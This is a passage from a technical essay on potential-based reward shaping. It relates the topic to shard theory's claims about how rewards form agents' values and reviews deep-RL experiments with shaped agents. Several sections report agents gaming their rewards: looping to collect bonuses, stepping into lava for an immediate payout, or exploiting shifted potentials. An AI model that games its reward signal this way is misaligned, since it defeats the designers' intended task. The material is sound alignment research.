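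In this example, the noise increases if the potential is negative or more than 1.71, which is twice the average return. Gupta and colleagues derive a similar condition for one-step episodes. They point out that it is likely to matter when designers try to set the potential to each state's optimal value, as they often do, because an untrained agent's returns may be far below that. They consider the equivalence with a baseline a limitation of potential-based shaping. Canonaco and colleagues prove the same equivalence but consider it an advantage, because a good baseline reduces noise and they get theirs by solving a simplified version of the task before the agent has collected any data.

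### Agents with a critic

Most deep reinforcement learning combines a policy with a critic. Shaping lowers the value of a state and of every action in it by the same amount, Φ(s), so the true advantage of each action stays the same, as Schulman and colleagues show.

A similar cancellation holds for a learned critic, even an inaccurate one. Let V be the critic of an unshaped agent, and suppose the shaped agent's critic is V − Φ. The shaped error is

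r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

which is the unshaped error. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, state this identity and describe it as the actor-critic form of Wiewiora's result.

This example uses the original potentials, with 0 at A, and an agent that takes each route half the time and has an accurate critic. The unshaped critic gives A a value of 0.855 and D a value of 0.9. The shaped critic gives them 0.855 and −0.1. When the shaped agent steps onto D, on the long route, it receives a reward of 0.9, and the error is 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.1) − 0.855 = −0.045. When it steps onto B, on the short route, it receives no reward, and the error is 0.9 × 1 − 0.855 = +0.045. The updates therefore make the agent more likely to choose the short route, even though only the step onto the long route earns an immediate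 reward. An unshaped agent gets no reward for either step, but its errors are the same.

Training discouraged the shaped agent from visiting D, though anyone reading a log of its rewards would conclude the opposite. Different rewards can produce the same reinforcement, and the table of four agents shows that equal rewards can produce different reinforcement. An argument that shaping changes an agent's values by changing what the agent is reinforced for therefore has to be about the updates.

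An agent that has never received a designer's bonus may still be learning from potential-based shaped rewards, supplied by its own critic. Schulman and colleagues show the connection in their work on generalized advantage estimation, now a standard part of actor-critic algorithms. The method estimates an action's advantage by adding up the temporal-difference errors that follow it, discounting each successive one by γλ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the estimate is only the next error, and at λ = 1 it is the complete return minus the critic's forecast. They point out that if the critic's value function V is used as the potential function Φ, the shaped reward on each step is exactly the temporal-difference error.

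A programmer could also make the updates match in agents that use neural networks. The shaped agent's critic would compute f(s) − Φ(s), where f is a network and Φ is the known potential. The critic's learning target and its output both fall by Φ(s), so f receives the same corrections as an ordinary unshaped critic. If the two agents start with the same weights and use the same random numbers, they finish with the same weights, apart from rounding. They would then behave identically in every situation, including situations that never came up in training, so they would have the same values on any definition. The shaping would also be useless, because a bonus can only speed up learning by changing some updates.

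### What breaks the match

The simplest case in which the updates differ is when the agent's exploration rule depends on the level of its value estimates. Suppose an agent picks actions in proportion to their estimated values. With estimates of 1 and 2, it takes the better action two times in three. If the designer adds 10 to both, it takes the better action only 12 times in 23. Grześ describes another such rule in the R-max algorithm, which treats any action the agent hasn't tried often enough as leading to an imaginary state with the highest possible value. Earlier researchers had argued that this optimism survives shaping if each state's potential is at least as high as its optimal value.

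Potentials that change during training also break the equivalence with initial values, as Müller and Kudenko note, even when the optimal policies are preserved. A designer sets initial values only once. If Φ(s) rises from 1 to 3 between two updates, the entry for an action tried before the change reflects a deduction of 1, while the entry for an action tried afterwards reflects a deduction of up to 3. The deduction is no longer the same for every action in the state, so it affects which action looks best until the agent has updated both entries.

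When a time limit stops an episode early, many programs use the critic's estimate of the last state in place of the rewards the agent would have gone on to receive. If the shaped critic is V − Φ, the potential of the last state has to stay in the bonus to cancel the −Φ in the critic's estimate. Setting this potential to zero, following Grześ's rule, shifts the last error by γΦ(last state). The rule suits programs that treat the time limit as a true end. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to zero at goals and in lava, where episodes really end, and leave it unchanged at the time limit.

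Many programs also divide rewards by a running measure of how much returns vary. Shaping changes that measure, so the task reward is scaled differently for the shaped agent. The bonuses can stop cancelling if the scale changes within an episode. If the program divides by 1 when the agent enters D and by 2 for the rest of the trip, the bonuses on the long route add up to 0.9 − 0.045 − 0.405 = 0.45 instead of zero. A real running measure changes much more slowly, so the amount left over in any one episode is small.

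The critic itself is a more serious problem, because at the start of training it usually knows nothing about Φ. Write e(s) for the amount by which the shaped critic's estimate exceeds V(s) − Φ(s), the estimate it would need for an exact match. The shaped error is then the unshaped error plus

γe(s′) − e(s).

This has the same form as a shaping bonus, with e as its potential. If both critics start at zero, e initially equals Φ and the updates include the whole bonus. As the shaped critic learns the offset, e shrinks and the bonus gradually disappears from the updates, though the agent still receives it as reward on every step.

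Adding up these extra terms with generalized advantage estimation gives the difference between the shaped and unshaped advantage of an action taken in state s₀:

−e(s₀) + γ(1 − λ)[e(s₁) + γλe(s₂) + (γλ)²e(s₃) + …].

The first term is a baseline. The rest depends on where the action leads, so it can favour one action over another. It is the same leftover that appeared when the agent's discount factor differed from the one in the bonus, with γλ in place of γ′, and it disappears when λ is 1.

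With λ = 0.5 and both critics at zero, the unshaped agent's estimated advantage is 0.45 for the short route and 0.2025 for the long one. The shaped agent's estimate is also 0.45 for the short route, but 0.855 for the long one. The first updates therefore push the two agents in different directions, both on average and on single trips. This effect fades as the critic learns, but by then the shaped agent may seldom try the short route.

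Some critics can never learn the offset. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agent sees only a small square of its maze, while the potential depends on the agent's position in the whole maze. If two places look alike but have different potentials, the critic must give both the same estimate, which cannot match V − Φ in both. The bonus then keeps supplying information that the critic doesn't have.

Neural networks raise another difficulty because they share weights between states. An update to a table changes one entry, whereas an update to a network changes its output for many states. Xiao and colleagues warn that their equivalence may fail for networks, since gradient descent can change two networks differently in response to the same error if they start with different weights. Wiewiora left open the question of agents with continuous states and suggested that shaping might have a real advantage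 there. A designer can use any function as a potential, including one that the agent's own network could not represent as its initial values.

The policy and the critic often share layers too, in which case the shaped critic's task can affect the features the policy receives. In the lobby example, an unshaped critic gives both corridors a value of 1, so it can be accurate without distinguishing them. With the bonus, the correct values are 0 for the carpeted corridor and 1 for the bare one, so training pushes the shared layers to detect green carpet. The policy can use this carpet detector, which the unshaped robot may lack, even if the two robots' temporal-difference errors are identical from then on.

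## What do shard-style accounts predict about shaped agents?

Training pushes the networks of shaped and unshaped agents in different directions when their updates differ, at least for a while. Shard theory is an account of how such updates form an agent's values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed it in 2022, drawing on reinforcement learning and on how people come to care about things.

### From reward to values

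David Udell explains the account with a baby and a lollipop in *Shard Theory* (2022). A newborn moves more or less at random until a lollipop ends up on its tongue and the sugar triggers innate reward circuitry. Credit assignment then determines which recent computations in the brain are strengthened. Udell imagines a crude version that strengthens whatever was running over the last 30 seconds but not just before. One such computation might be roughly "if there is a bright red disk in front of me, reach for it". It becomes more likely to run the next time a red disk appears, and it is strengthened further if reaching brings sugar again.

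These computations can link up. If crying brings a lollipop close enough for the baby to see, credit assignment strengthens the crying too, and crying now leads to reaching. Udell uses "shard" to mean a computation that steers behaviour in a particular context. Credit assignment also strengthens random twitches that happened to precede the sugar, but these don't grow into shards because they don't reliably lead to more sugar. A response lasts if its trigger regularly accompanies reinforcement. The learner must also be able to detect the trigger, since a shard can't respond to something the network doesn't represent.

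In an artificial agent, the policy-gradient update assigns credit. Leon Lang, in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, pictures the trained policy as a forest. The trunk of each tree is an action that led directly to reinforcement, and the branches are actions that led to states closer to the trunk. The agent may then perform an action for its own sake that was once only a step towards reward. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) describes shards as cached behaviours, meaning that the agent repeats what worked in training instead of calculating what would bring the most reward. Lang points out that if someone replaced the reward function with one that never gave reward, some algorithms would stop updating the policy, and the agent would behave exactly as before.

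Turner calls these influences on decisions "values". In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he explains that someone who values success at school has an influence that, in a range of contexts, favours plans leading to things like learning and good grades. He expects trained AI systems to have many such influences by default, as people do.

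### The chisel and the dog

Turner's best-known slogan is "reward is not the optimization target". He means that trained agents generally won't make reward itself their main goal. He also means that a reward function supplies updates to a network rather than stating what the designer wants. He compares it to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue.

In Turner's example, a trainer wants a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat makes the dog more likely to lift its paws again, which is a step towards standing. Anyone who took the treats as a description of the trainer's goal would get it wrong, because the trainer doesn't care about lifted paws as such.

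Ng, Harada and Russell treated the reward function as the definition of the task, while Turner is mainly concerned with what a bonus does to the agent's network. The dog's treats also aren't potential-based, since that would require the trainer to take a treat back whenever the paws came down.

Turner discusses shaping again in *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, where he quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano accepted that partial credit and careful shaping matter in practice, but thought of them as hints about how to earn the real reward. Training might mostly follow the hints at first, then shift towards the real reward. Turner replied that shaping seemed fine to him, because the point of reward is to update the agent's cognition.

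Neither of them was discussing potential-based shaping, and the main shard texts don't mention it by name, so any prediction about it has to come from their general claims.

### The prediction for a shaped agent

In the two-route example, suppose D, the first stop on the long route, is a landmark such as a red tower. If the critic starts at zero, the shaped agent's errors on its first long trip are 0.9 for approaching the tower, −0.1 for moving on to E, and 0 for reaching the goal. The unshaped agent's errors for the same steps are 0, 0 and 1.

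The later penalties cancel the bonus in the return, but they affect different computations from the ones the bonus affects. The bonus of 0.9 strengthens whatever made the agent turn towards the tower, and the −0.1 penalty weakens whatever made it move on. On the last step, the penalty of 1 cancels the reward for reaching the goal, so arriving there strengthens nothing. A shard theorist would therefore expect the first trip to strengthen something like "approach the tower" in the shaped agent and something like "approach the goal" in the unshaped one.

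A simple calculation shows how long such a push can last. Suppose an experimenter makes both agents alternate between the long and short routes, starting with the long one. Each agent keeps a preference for each choice at A and adds to it every error that follows that choice. The critics have a learning rate of 0.5. The table gives the preference for the short route minus the preference for the long one:

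| Trips so far | Unshaped agent | Shaped agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −1.35 |
| 10 | 1.65 | −2.50 |
| 20 | 2.52 | −2.02 |
| 54 | 4.58 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 7.34 | 2.78 |

The shaped agent starts to prefer the short route only after 54 trips. If a softmax rule turned its preferences into probabilities, it would choose the short route 8% of the time after 10 trips and 94% of the time after 100. An agent that made its own choices would probably take longer to recover, because at first it would seldom try the short route.

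The gap between the two agents settles at 4.56, because the critic's learning stops the early push from growing but does not reverse it. The gap affects behaviour less and less here, because the tower is on the worse route and each further pair of trips favours the short route by about 0.12.

If the tower stood at B, on the short route, nothing in training would discourage the agent from approaching it. An influence towards the tower could then survive indefinitely, and nobody would notice it until the tower and the goal were in different places. In its strongest form, the shard prediction is that early rewards for approaching a landmark may leave a lasting influence towards it, provided that following the influence never reduces the agent's reward in training.

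But an unshaped agent could acquire the same influence. Lang notes that when an agent has a critic, training strengthens actions that lead to states with a higher value estimate than the previous state. Once the critic has learned that B is close to the goal, approaching the tower produces a positive error even without a bonus. The account therefore supports a difference in how early the influence forms, and perhaps in how strong it is, but not in whether it forms.

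### Rewards or updates?

If a shaped agent and an unshaped agent start with the same weights and receive the same updates, they end up with the same network, and so with the same shards. Their updates match, for example, when the shaped agent's critic starts with the potentials already subtracted. So the fact that the shaped agent received 0.9 for approaching the tower isn't enough to predict that it will come to value towers.

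Counting updates is also closer to what shard theorists have written. Turner writes in *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* that changing the loss function, the measure of error that drives the updates, probably affects different learning algorithms differently. A comment on Lang's article similarly distinguishes steering towards reward from steering towards an increase in the agent's own estimate of value.

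Turner and Michael Einhorn give the clearest example in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (2023). An agent completes the phrase "We had a" with "wedding", which earns 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. It starts out equally likely to choose either, and its critic predicts a reward of 0. It chooses "wedding", gets an error of 1, and becomes 73% likely to choose "wedding" again. The critic now predicts 1. When the agent next tries "party", it earns 0.5, which is less than predicted. The update therefore makes "party" less likely even though its reward was positive, and the probability of "wedding" rises to 82%. The critic's estimate then falls to 0.5, so the next "wedding" again earns more than predicted. This cycle can repeat until the agent almost never chooses "party".

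The usual rule subtracts the estimated value of the state. Turner and Einhorn propose subtracting the estimated value of the chosen action instead. Training then stops strengthening an action once the agent has learned its value, and the probability of choosing "wedding" settles at a little over 60%.

Their rule would also remove the permanent gap between the shaped and unshaped agents in the two-route example. With a learning rate of 1, the errors credited to a choice add up to the total change in its estimate. For the turn towards the tower, that total is 0.81 with or without shaping. The shaped agent's errors are 0.9 on its first trip and −0.09 on its second. So whether early shaping has a lasting effect can depend on the learning rule, even when the rewards and the experience are the same.

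This result holds for a table and may not carry over to networks. Einhorn tried the rule on a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models) that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO, a standard algorithm, quickly learned the best strategy, alternating between cooperating and defecting. With the new rule, the network didn't settle on a single strategy, and its results varied between trials.

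Counting updates leads to a stranger prediction when each state's potential is its optimal value, the "ideal" potential that Müller and Kudenko tested. In the two-route example, every step of the short route earns exactly 0, and the only non-zero reward is −0.09, for turning towards D. If the critic starts at zero, reaching the goal never produces an error. The agent still learns the short route, because making the wrong turn less likely makes the right one more likely. The critic also comes to expect an occasional wrong turn, so the right turn at A produces small positive errors.

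An unshaped agent gets an error of 1 the first time it reaches the goal. If values grow out of reinforcement as Udell describes, the two agents should differ more here than in the tower example, since training never strengthens the shaped agent's final step to the goal. Shard theory is of little help in predicting the size of the difference. According to a summary by Lawrence Chan that Lang quotes, the theory does not specify how much weight each shard has or how their influences combine into an action.

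### Would training remove the influence?

Christiano was sceptical of Turner's argument about reward. He replied that if one policy earns more reward than another, that is already a strong reason to expect gradient descent, the method that adjusts the network, to find the higher-earning policy. He would usually expect training to favour an agent that chose actions for the reward it predicted over one that merely tried to complete the task, provided the first agent understood its situation well enough.

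A commenter on Turner's *four usages of loss in ai*, writing from the viewpoint of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, adds that training should correct high-loss behaviour, given enough time, and that low loss across many training environments is some reason to expect low loss in new ones. The commenter challenges Turner to show that reasoning about individual updates gives better predictions about existing systems, or at least useful additional ones.

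Both of Christiano's points are relevant to the shaped agent. Approaching the tower on the long route reduces the agent's return by 0.09, and training eventually corrects this mistake. If the agent instead came to pursue the shaped return exactly as defined in training, the invariance theorem would apply and the bonus would not change its best policies.

When the tower is on the best route, selection for reward is less able to separate a policy that heads for the tower from one that heads for the goal, because both earn the same reward throughout training. Correction also depends on experience. In a published dialogue with Lang and Grietzer, Pope gives the example of a system that could easily take cocaine but never tries it, so it never receives the drug's reinforcement, however rewarding the drug would be. Similarly, an agent that nearly always goes to the tower gets few chances to learn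 that the other route is better.

Christiano's suggestion of treating the bonus as a temporary hint has a further effect when the agent has a critic. Suppose the shaped critic has become accurate for an agent that takes each route half the time, with estimates of 0.855 for A and −0.1 for D. The designer now stops the bonus. On the next long trip, stepping towards the tower earns nothing, and the error is

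0 + 0.9 × (−0.1) − 0.855 = −0.945.

With the bonus still in place, it would have been −0.045. The critic's estimates still include the bonus, so removing the bonus works like adding the opposite one until the critic adjusts.

Under the earlier schedule of alternating trips, this reverse push adds up to 4.56, which exactly closes the gap the bonus had opened and leaves the agent with the same preferences as one that never received a bonus. Reducing the bonus gradually would have the same total effect in smaller steps. This exact cancellation depends on a tabular agent, a critic that has fully learned the potentials, and the same pattern of trips before and after. Still, a shard theorist who counts updates should expect an agent whose bonus stops during training to differ from one that receives it to the end.

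### The network and the environment

*What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* (2026) lists among the theory's main theses that values depend heavily on the path of training and relatively little on the network's architecture. Critics who emphasize simplicity expect the reverse, that a network tends towards the rules that are easiest for it to learn, whatever the order of its early rewards.

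Suppose the robots in the lobby both walk down the carpeted corridor throughout training. Both may learn to follow green carpet if their networks pick up colour much more easily than anything about kitchens, or to look for the kitchen if that is easier to recognize. The bonus would make no difference to their values in either case. But it could matter when two rules are about equally easy to learn, or when it determines which corridor a robot becomes familiar with.

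This disagreement is partly one of degree, because none of the shard texts claims that rewards alone determine what an agent becomes. Lang's summary of shard theory includes among the factors the network's starting weights, the learning algorithm, the order of tasks and the environment.

In the dialogue with Pope and Peli Grietzer, Lang argued for the importance of the environment. Playing devil's advocate, he imagined an agent rewarded only for winning a board game in which other players cooperate with it only if it is friendly. Training would reinforce friendliness even though the reward function has no term for it. Grietzer concluded that what matters is the reinforcement schedule (which behaviour gets reinforced and when), which the reward function and the environment produce together. Lang was unsure how far to trust the argument, since people who gain power often lose much of their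 morality.

Pope added that in such a game, rewarding the agent for "winning" or for "winning and being nice" would make no difference, because only nice players ever win. The two reward functions are described differently but produce the same rewards. Potential-based shaping with a matched critic is a stronger case, because the rewards themselves differ and the updates are still the same.

In the tower example, the environment could easily matter more than the bonus. If the tower stood in a random place in each training episode, heading for it would often waste time, and training would weaken that tendency in both agents. If it always stood next to the goal, both agents could learn to head for it. Shaping could make the most difference between these extremes, or early in training, before the agent has seen enough cases where the tower and goal are apart.

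### How Turner's position changed

Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as a general claim and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The original wording suggests that a reward for approaching the tower always strengthens the computations that led the agent there, but it does not when the critic already expects the reward.

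In September 2023 Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't plan with a model of the world. Lang had already raised doubts about planning systems such as MuZero, which seem to search for actions with a high predicted value. Turner had also assumed that an agent would not be thinking about reward early in training. In 2025 he acknowledged that a language model may already have learned to do so from text, and that reinforcement learning could then strengthen those thoughts.

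Turner has also become less committed to predicting which shards will form, because he no longer expects networks to be agents in their own right. Lang reports Turner saying that calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake. Lang agreed with much of the account but struggled to derive non-obvious, testable predictions from it about ordinary policy-gradient agents. Udell had doubts from the start, writing in 2022 that the attempt was "probably not going to pan out", although he thought rival accounts of learned values had little support either.

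## How does shaping change learning in deep networks?

According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a bad potential can slow learning by an arbitrarily large amount and draw the agent away from the useful parts of a task, even when the best policies stay the same. Experiments with deep networks show how large such effects can be, and a few also test their causes.

### Two small mazes

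Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained 160 agents on two small tasks, with ten runs in each condition. For a given task and field of view, they varied only the reward.

The agent starts in one corner of a 9-by-9 grid and has to reach the opposite corner within 324 steps. A barrier with a single gap lies in between. In one task the barrier is a wall, and in the other it is a line of lava. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. Each episode uses a new map, so the agent can't memorize where the gap is. Reaching the goal earns slightly less than 1, depending on how long the agent took. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 part of the grid. Every agent trained for three million steps with PPO, using an actor and a critic. Khabibullaev and Dandekar registered their main comparisons and statistical tests before the runs.

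They compared two potentials. One depends on the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, and the other on the length of the shortest path around them. Both are −1 at the start and rise to 0 at the goal. The table gives the average success rate over all of training, with the number of runs out of ten that never learned the task in brackets.

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
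|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 56% (1) | 45% (3) | 84% (0) |
| Lava, 5×5 | 44% (2) | 45% (1) | 79% (0) |
| Wall, 7×7 | 89% (0) | 90% (0) | 88% (0) |
| Wall, 5×5 | 94% (0) | 82% (0) | 65% (3) |

On the lava task, the shortest-path potential helped with both the smaller view (p = 0.007) and the larger view, though the gain with the larger view was only just statistically significant (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons). The straight-line potential made no reliable difference.

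The unshaped agents' failures suggest why. With the larger view, they often died at the very start of training but later mostly ran out of time, and in 88% of those timeouts the agent had not crossed the lava line. These agents had learned to avoid the lava but not to find the gap. The shortest-path potential leads the agent through the gap, while the straight-line potential leads it towards the goal even where lava is in the way.

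On the wall task, the unshaped agents already succeeded about nine times in ten, so shaping could improve their success rate only slightly. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential reliably slowed learning (p = 0.002). Agents trained with the shortest-path potential had an even lower average, but their runs varied so much that the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the agents on new maps, but these followed the same rules as the training maps, with the goal always in the same far corner. An agent that had learned to look for the goal could get the same score as one that had learned to head for that corner. The results show that shaping changed how well the agents learned, but they can't show whether it changed what the agents pursued. The other experiments below have the same limit, because they measure speed, failures and final performance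 on tasks like those used in training.

### Early deaths in the lava

Shaping made the agents die more often in the first 500,000 steps. With the larger view, 22.5% of the unshaped agents' episodes ended in lava, compared with 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line one. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted an increase from the rule that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. The potentials are negative everywhere else, so they rise to zero when the episode ends, even if the agent dies. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5. Stepping into lava there earns an immediate bonus of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12.

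An agent that walks on to the goal also collects 0.5 in discounted bonuses, plus the task reward, so dying is never the best choice. But the bonuses on the way to the goal are small and spread out, and until the critic has learned the potentials, a step into lava produces a large positive error. Toro Icarte and colleagues had described the same side effect in *Reward Machines* (2020). In their coffee-fetching example, an agent that breaks a decoration ends the episode in failure and receives a bonus of 0.9 or 1.0. Giving bad endings a lower potential than good ones would remove this bonus, but it would also remove the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

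The rule about endings is probably only part of the explanation. It applies to both potentials, yet with the larger view the straight-line potential led to nearly twice as many deaths as the shortest-path one. A likely reason is that the straight-line potential also rewards the agent for walking up to the lava in places where there is no gap.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to keep agents away from the lava by lowering the straight-line potential by about 0.12 on the squares next to it. The early death rate was 56.3%, no better than before, and learning was no faster. One reason this was unlikely to work is that a step into lava now starts from a lower potential and still ends at zero, so its shaping reward is about 0.12 higher than before. The change also lowers the potential of squares that the agent has to cross to reach the gap.

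Most of the agents with the shortest-path potential recovered. Those with the larger view averaged a 93% success rate at the end of training, so few of their episodes can still have ended in lava. Training mostly removed any tendency to step into lava that the early bonuses had given them, because acting on it forfeited the task reward.

### Agents that go round in circles

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested a bonus that was not potential-based. It rewarded every reduction in straight-line distance, with no penalty when the agent moved back. None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned its task, and in testing they looped in almost every episode. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns. Repeating this forever earns up to about 2 in discounted reward, comparable to the return from reaching the goal. Most agents did learn when the same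 distance signal was in potential-based form.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, found a similar contrast in Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to reach a flag. They trained PPO agents with ten random seeds per condition. A direct reward for distance from the bottom of the valley led agents to avoid the flag and keep collecting the reward. Turning the distance into a potential removed this problem but didn't help the agents learn. They suggest it didn't help because the car lost reward every time it rolled back, which it has to do to gain speed. A potential based on the furthest distance the car had reached so far in training, which doesn't fall when the car rolls back, did speed up learning. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), converting an exploration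 bonus into potential-based form likewise kept agents from settling on worse policies in two other small environments, DoorKey and Cliff Walking.

Potential-based shaping did not prevent all loops, however. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained ten agents with the shortest-path potential on the wall task with the smaller view, and three never learned. Almost all of those three agents' training episodes ran to the time limit, and in testing they looped every time. The other seven finished with success rates of at least 94%, and all ten unshaped agents learned.

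One suspect was a small payment for simply staying in the episode. The bonus splits into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′).

The first part rewards progress. With γ at 0.99 and a negative potential, the second part adds a small positive reward on every step, even when the agent turns on the spot or bumps into a wall. At the start it is 0.01 per step, which comes to 3.24 over a full episode before discounting. On a successful trip of 20 steps, the agent collects only about 0.1 from this part. In the three failed runs, the agent earned more in total in episodes that timed out (2.51 to 2.77) than in episodes where it reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

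Those totals are undiscounted. With discounting, reaching the goal is still better, as the theorem requires. But PPO gives most weight to the next few rewards and relies on the critic for the rest, rather than comparing the discounted returns of whole episodes, so small, steady rewards might still mislead it.

To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to every potential except at the end of an episode. Standing still then gave a small negative reward instead of a small positive one. Two of ten runs still never learned, and looping was about as common as before. They concluded that the small positive reward alone does not explain the failures. They had used the same ten random seeds in both tests, and only one of the three that failed the first time failed again.

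The test was confounded because adding 1 also weakened the reward for reaching the goal. The shortest route on these maps is 12 moves, so the potential one move from the goal became 11/12, and shaping subtracted about 0.92 from the reward on the last step. An agent that arrives after 20 steps gets a task reward of 0.94, which leaves only about 0.03 for reaching the goal. This weaker reward could have caused the two new failures, in which case the small reward might still have contributed to the original three.

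Khabibullaev and Dandekar name two other possible explanations but tested neither. One is that reward normalization changed the scale of the task reward. There is separate evidence that PPO can be sensitive to scale. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained PPO agents to trade in a simulated market. When they multiplied every reward by 100, which does not affect which policy is best, the average payoff fell from about −6 to −35, and it fell in all five runs.

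The other possible explanation is that the critic couldn't learn the potentials from its small view. This would explain why all ten shortest-path agents learned the wall task with the larger view. But all ten also learned the lava task with the smaller view, so the critic's small view can't cause the failure by itself. Perhaps the lava helped by ending some wandering episodes before the agent could settle into a loop.

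A registered comparison of the two view sizes measured how many steps the agents took to reach the goal after crossing the barrier, and found no detectable change in the benefit of shaping. The cause of the loops is still unknown.

### Even a perfect potential may not help

Wong and Campajola's market game is useful because its best strategy is known exactly. The agent plays a broker who chooses how fast to trade at each moment. They used the true optimal value of each state as the potential, which should be the most informative potential possible. The shaped reward then gives the agent immediate feedback on each trade. On average, it is zero if the trade is optimal and otherwise falls with the square of the error.

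One experiment compared five pairs of agents, with one shaped and one unshaped agent in each pair. The agents in each pair had the same starting weights, market data and settings. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and helped in three of the five pairs. In the same game, unshaped agents scored around −6 or −7, while the best strategy scores 0.13. The experiment is too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit, but a reward that graded every action clearly wasn't enough for the agents to learn the best strategy.

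Noise may be part of the reason. The potential changes with every random movement of the market, and shaping increased the spread of the rewards by about 75%. In a related test on unshaped agents, Wong and Campajola also found that the critics identified the better of two similar trades only 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

A potential can also fail because of its overall level. Müller and Kudenko had recommended shifting every potential by a constant to suit the starting estimates. They tried several shifts on a grid with three different starting values for the Q-table. When only the goal gave a reward, agents converged within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the starting value. When every step gave a reward of −1 instead, the matching shift worked very quickly in some of the five runs and not at all in others. In some of the failed runs, the agent kept returning to a square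 where an earlier episode had timed out, because the shift gave a large bonus for ending an episode anywhere.

They also tested shifts with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, with ten runs for each shift. In Mountain Car, where every step gives a reward of −1, they used the car's speed as the potential. The agents reliably solved the task only with no shift or with a shift that added 1 to the reward on every ordinary step. Adding 1 worked best because it cancels the −1 reward.

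Their other test was Cart Pole, in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. The agents learned faster than without shaping when the shift lowered the reward on ordinary steps or left it unchanged. They scored close to zero with every shift that raised it.

The lava results suggest a possible reason. With γ at 0.99, a shift that adds 1 to the reward on each ordinary step has to lower every potential by 100. The potential still has to be zero when the episode ends, so the final step gains 100. In Cart Pole, an episode ends early only if the pole falls or the cart runs off the track. The shift gives no policy an advantage over a whole episode if the program handles the time limit correctly, but dropping the pole still brings a very large immediate reward.

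### Potentials that a network supplies

A designer who has no good guess about which states are promising can take the potential from the agent's own network. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) used the agent's current value estimate, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential, so the potential changed as the agent learned. They trained DQN on 40 Atari games with five runs per setting. Shaping improved the score by more than 10% in 21 games and lowered it in six. These figures overstate the benefit, because for each game they use whichever of six values of η worked best.

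It may seem odd that this helps at all, since the agent's own estimates contain no new information about the game. For a learner that only estimates the values of states, setting Φ = ηV makes the temporal-difference error

r + γ(1 + η)V(s′) − (1 + η)V(s) = (1 + η)[r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s)].

An unshaped learner would make the same updates if its learning rate were multiplied by 1 + η and its rewards divided by 1 + η. An η of about 2 did best across the games, which is equivalent to tripling the learning rate and cutting the rewards to a third.

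DQN also has to learn action values, and Adamczyk and colleagues show that shaping then also discourages large differences between those values. The equivalence therefore only roughly describes what happened in the Atari games, but it suggests that some of the benefit could have come from a higher learning rate, which a designer can set without adding a bonus.

Bahrpeyma points out that this kind of method creates a feedback loop, because the agent's estimates affect the rewards that train them. As a safeguard, Bahrpeyma suggests taking the potential from a copy of the network that changes more slowly. Adamczyk and colleagues also expected the slower copy to work better, but found that the fast-changing network gave much better results. Their proof that learning converges is of little help here, because it covers values of η only up to (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 when γ is 0.99.

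Potentials can also come from a separate model that judges progress. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, showed pairs of camera images to a model that interprets both images and text, and asked which image was closer to the goal. They trained a potential on its answers and used it to teach simulated robot arms tasks such as pressing a button or opening a microwave. Shaping sped up learning on all five tasks in their main comparison. When they instead added the output of a similarly trained reward model directly to the reward, it interfered with learning on three of the five.

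Müller and Kudenko then replaced the image model with a labeller that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate, and ran 20 training runs at each rate in which an arm learned to open a door. When most answers were wrong, the potential rewarded the arm for moving away from its goal, and at first these agents tended to do worse than unshaped ones. But they still learned to open the door, even when every answer was wrong, and eventually did better than the unshaped agents. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a misleading potential made the arm explore more.

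This is a severe test of whether early rewards have lasting effects. The agents received rewards for moving in the wrong direction and still ended up opening the door. As with the lava deaths, though, a lasting tendency to avoid the goal would have reduced their reward throughout training, so the result provides little evidence about a tendency that reduces reward only after the situation changes.

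### A running robot

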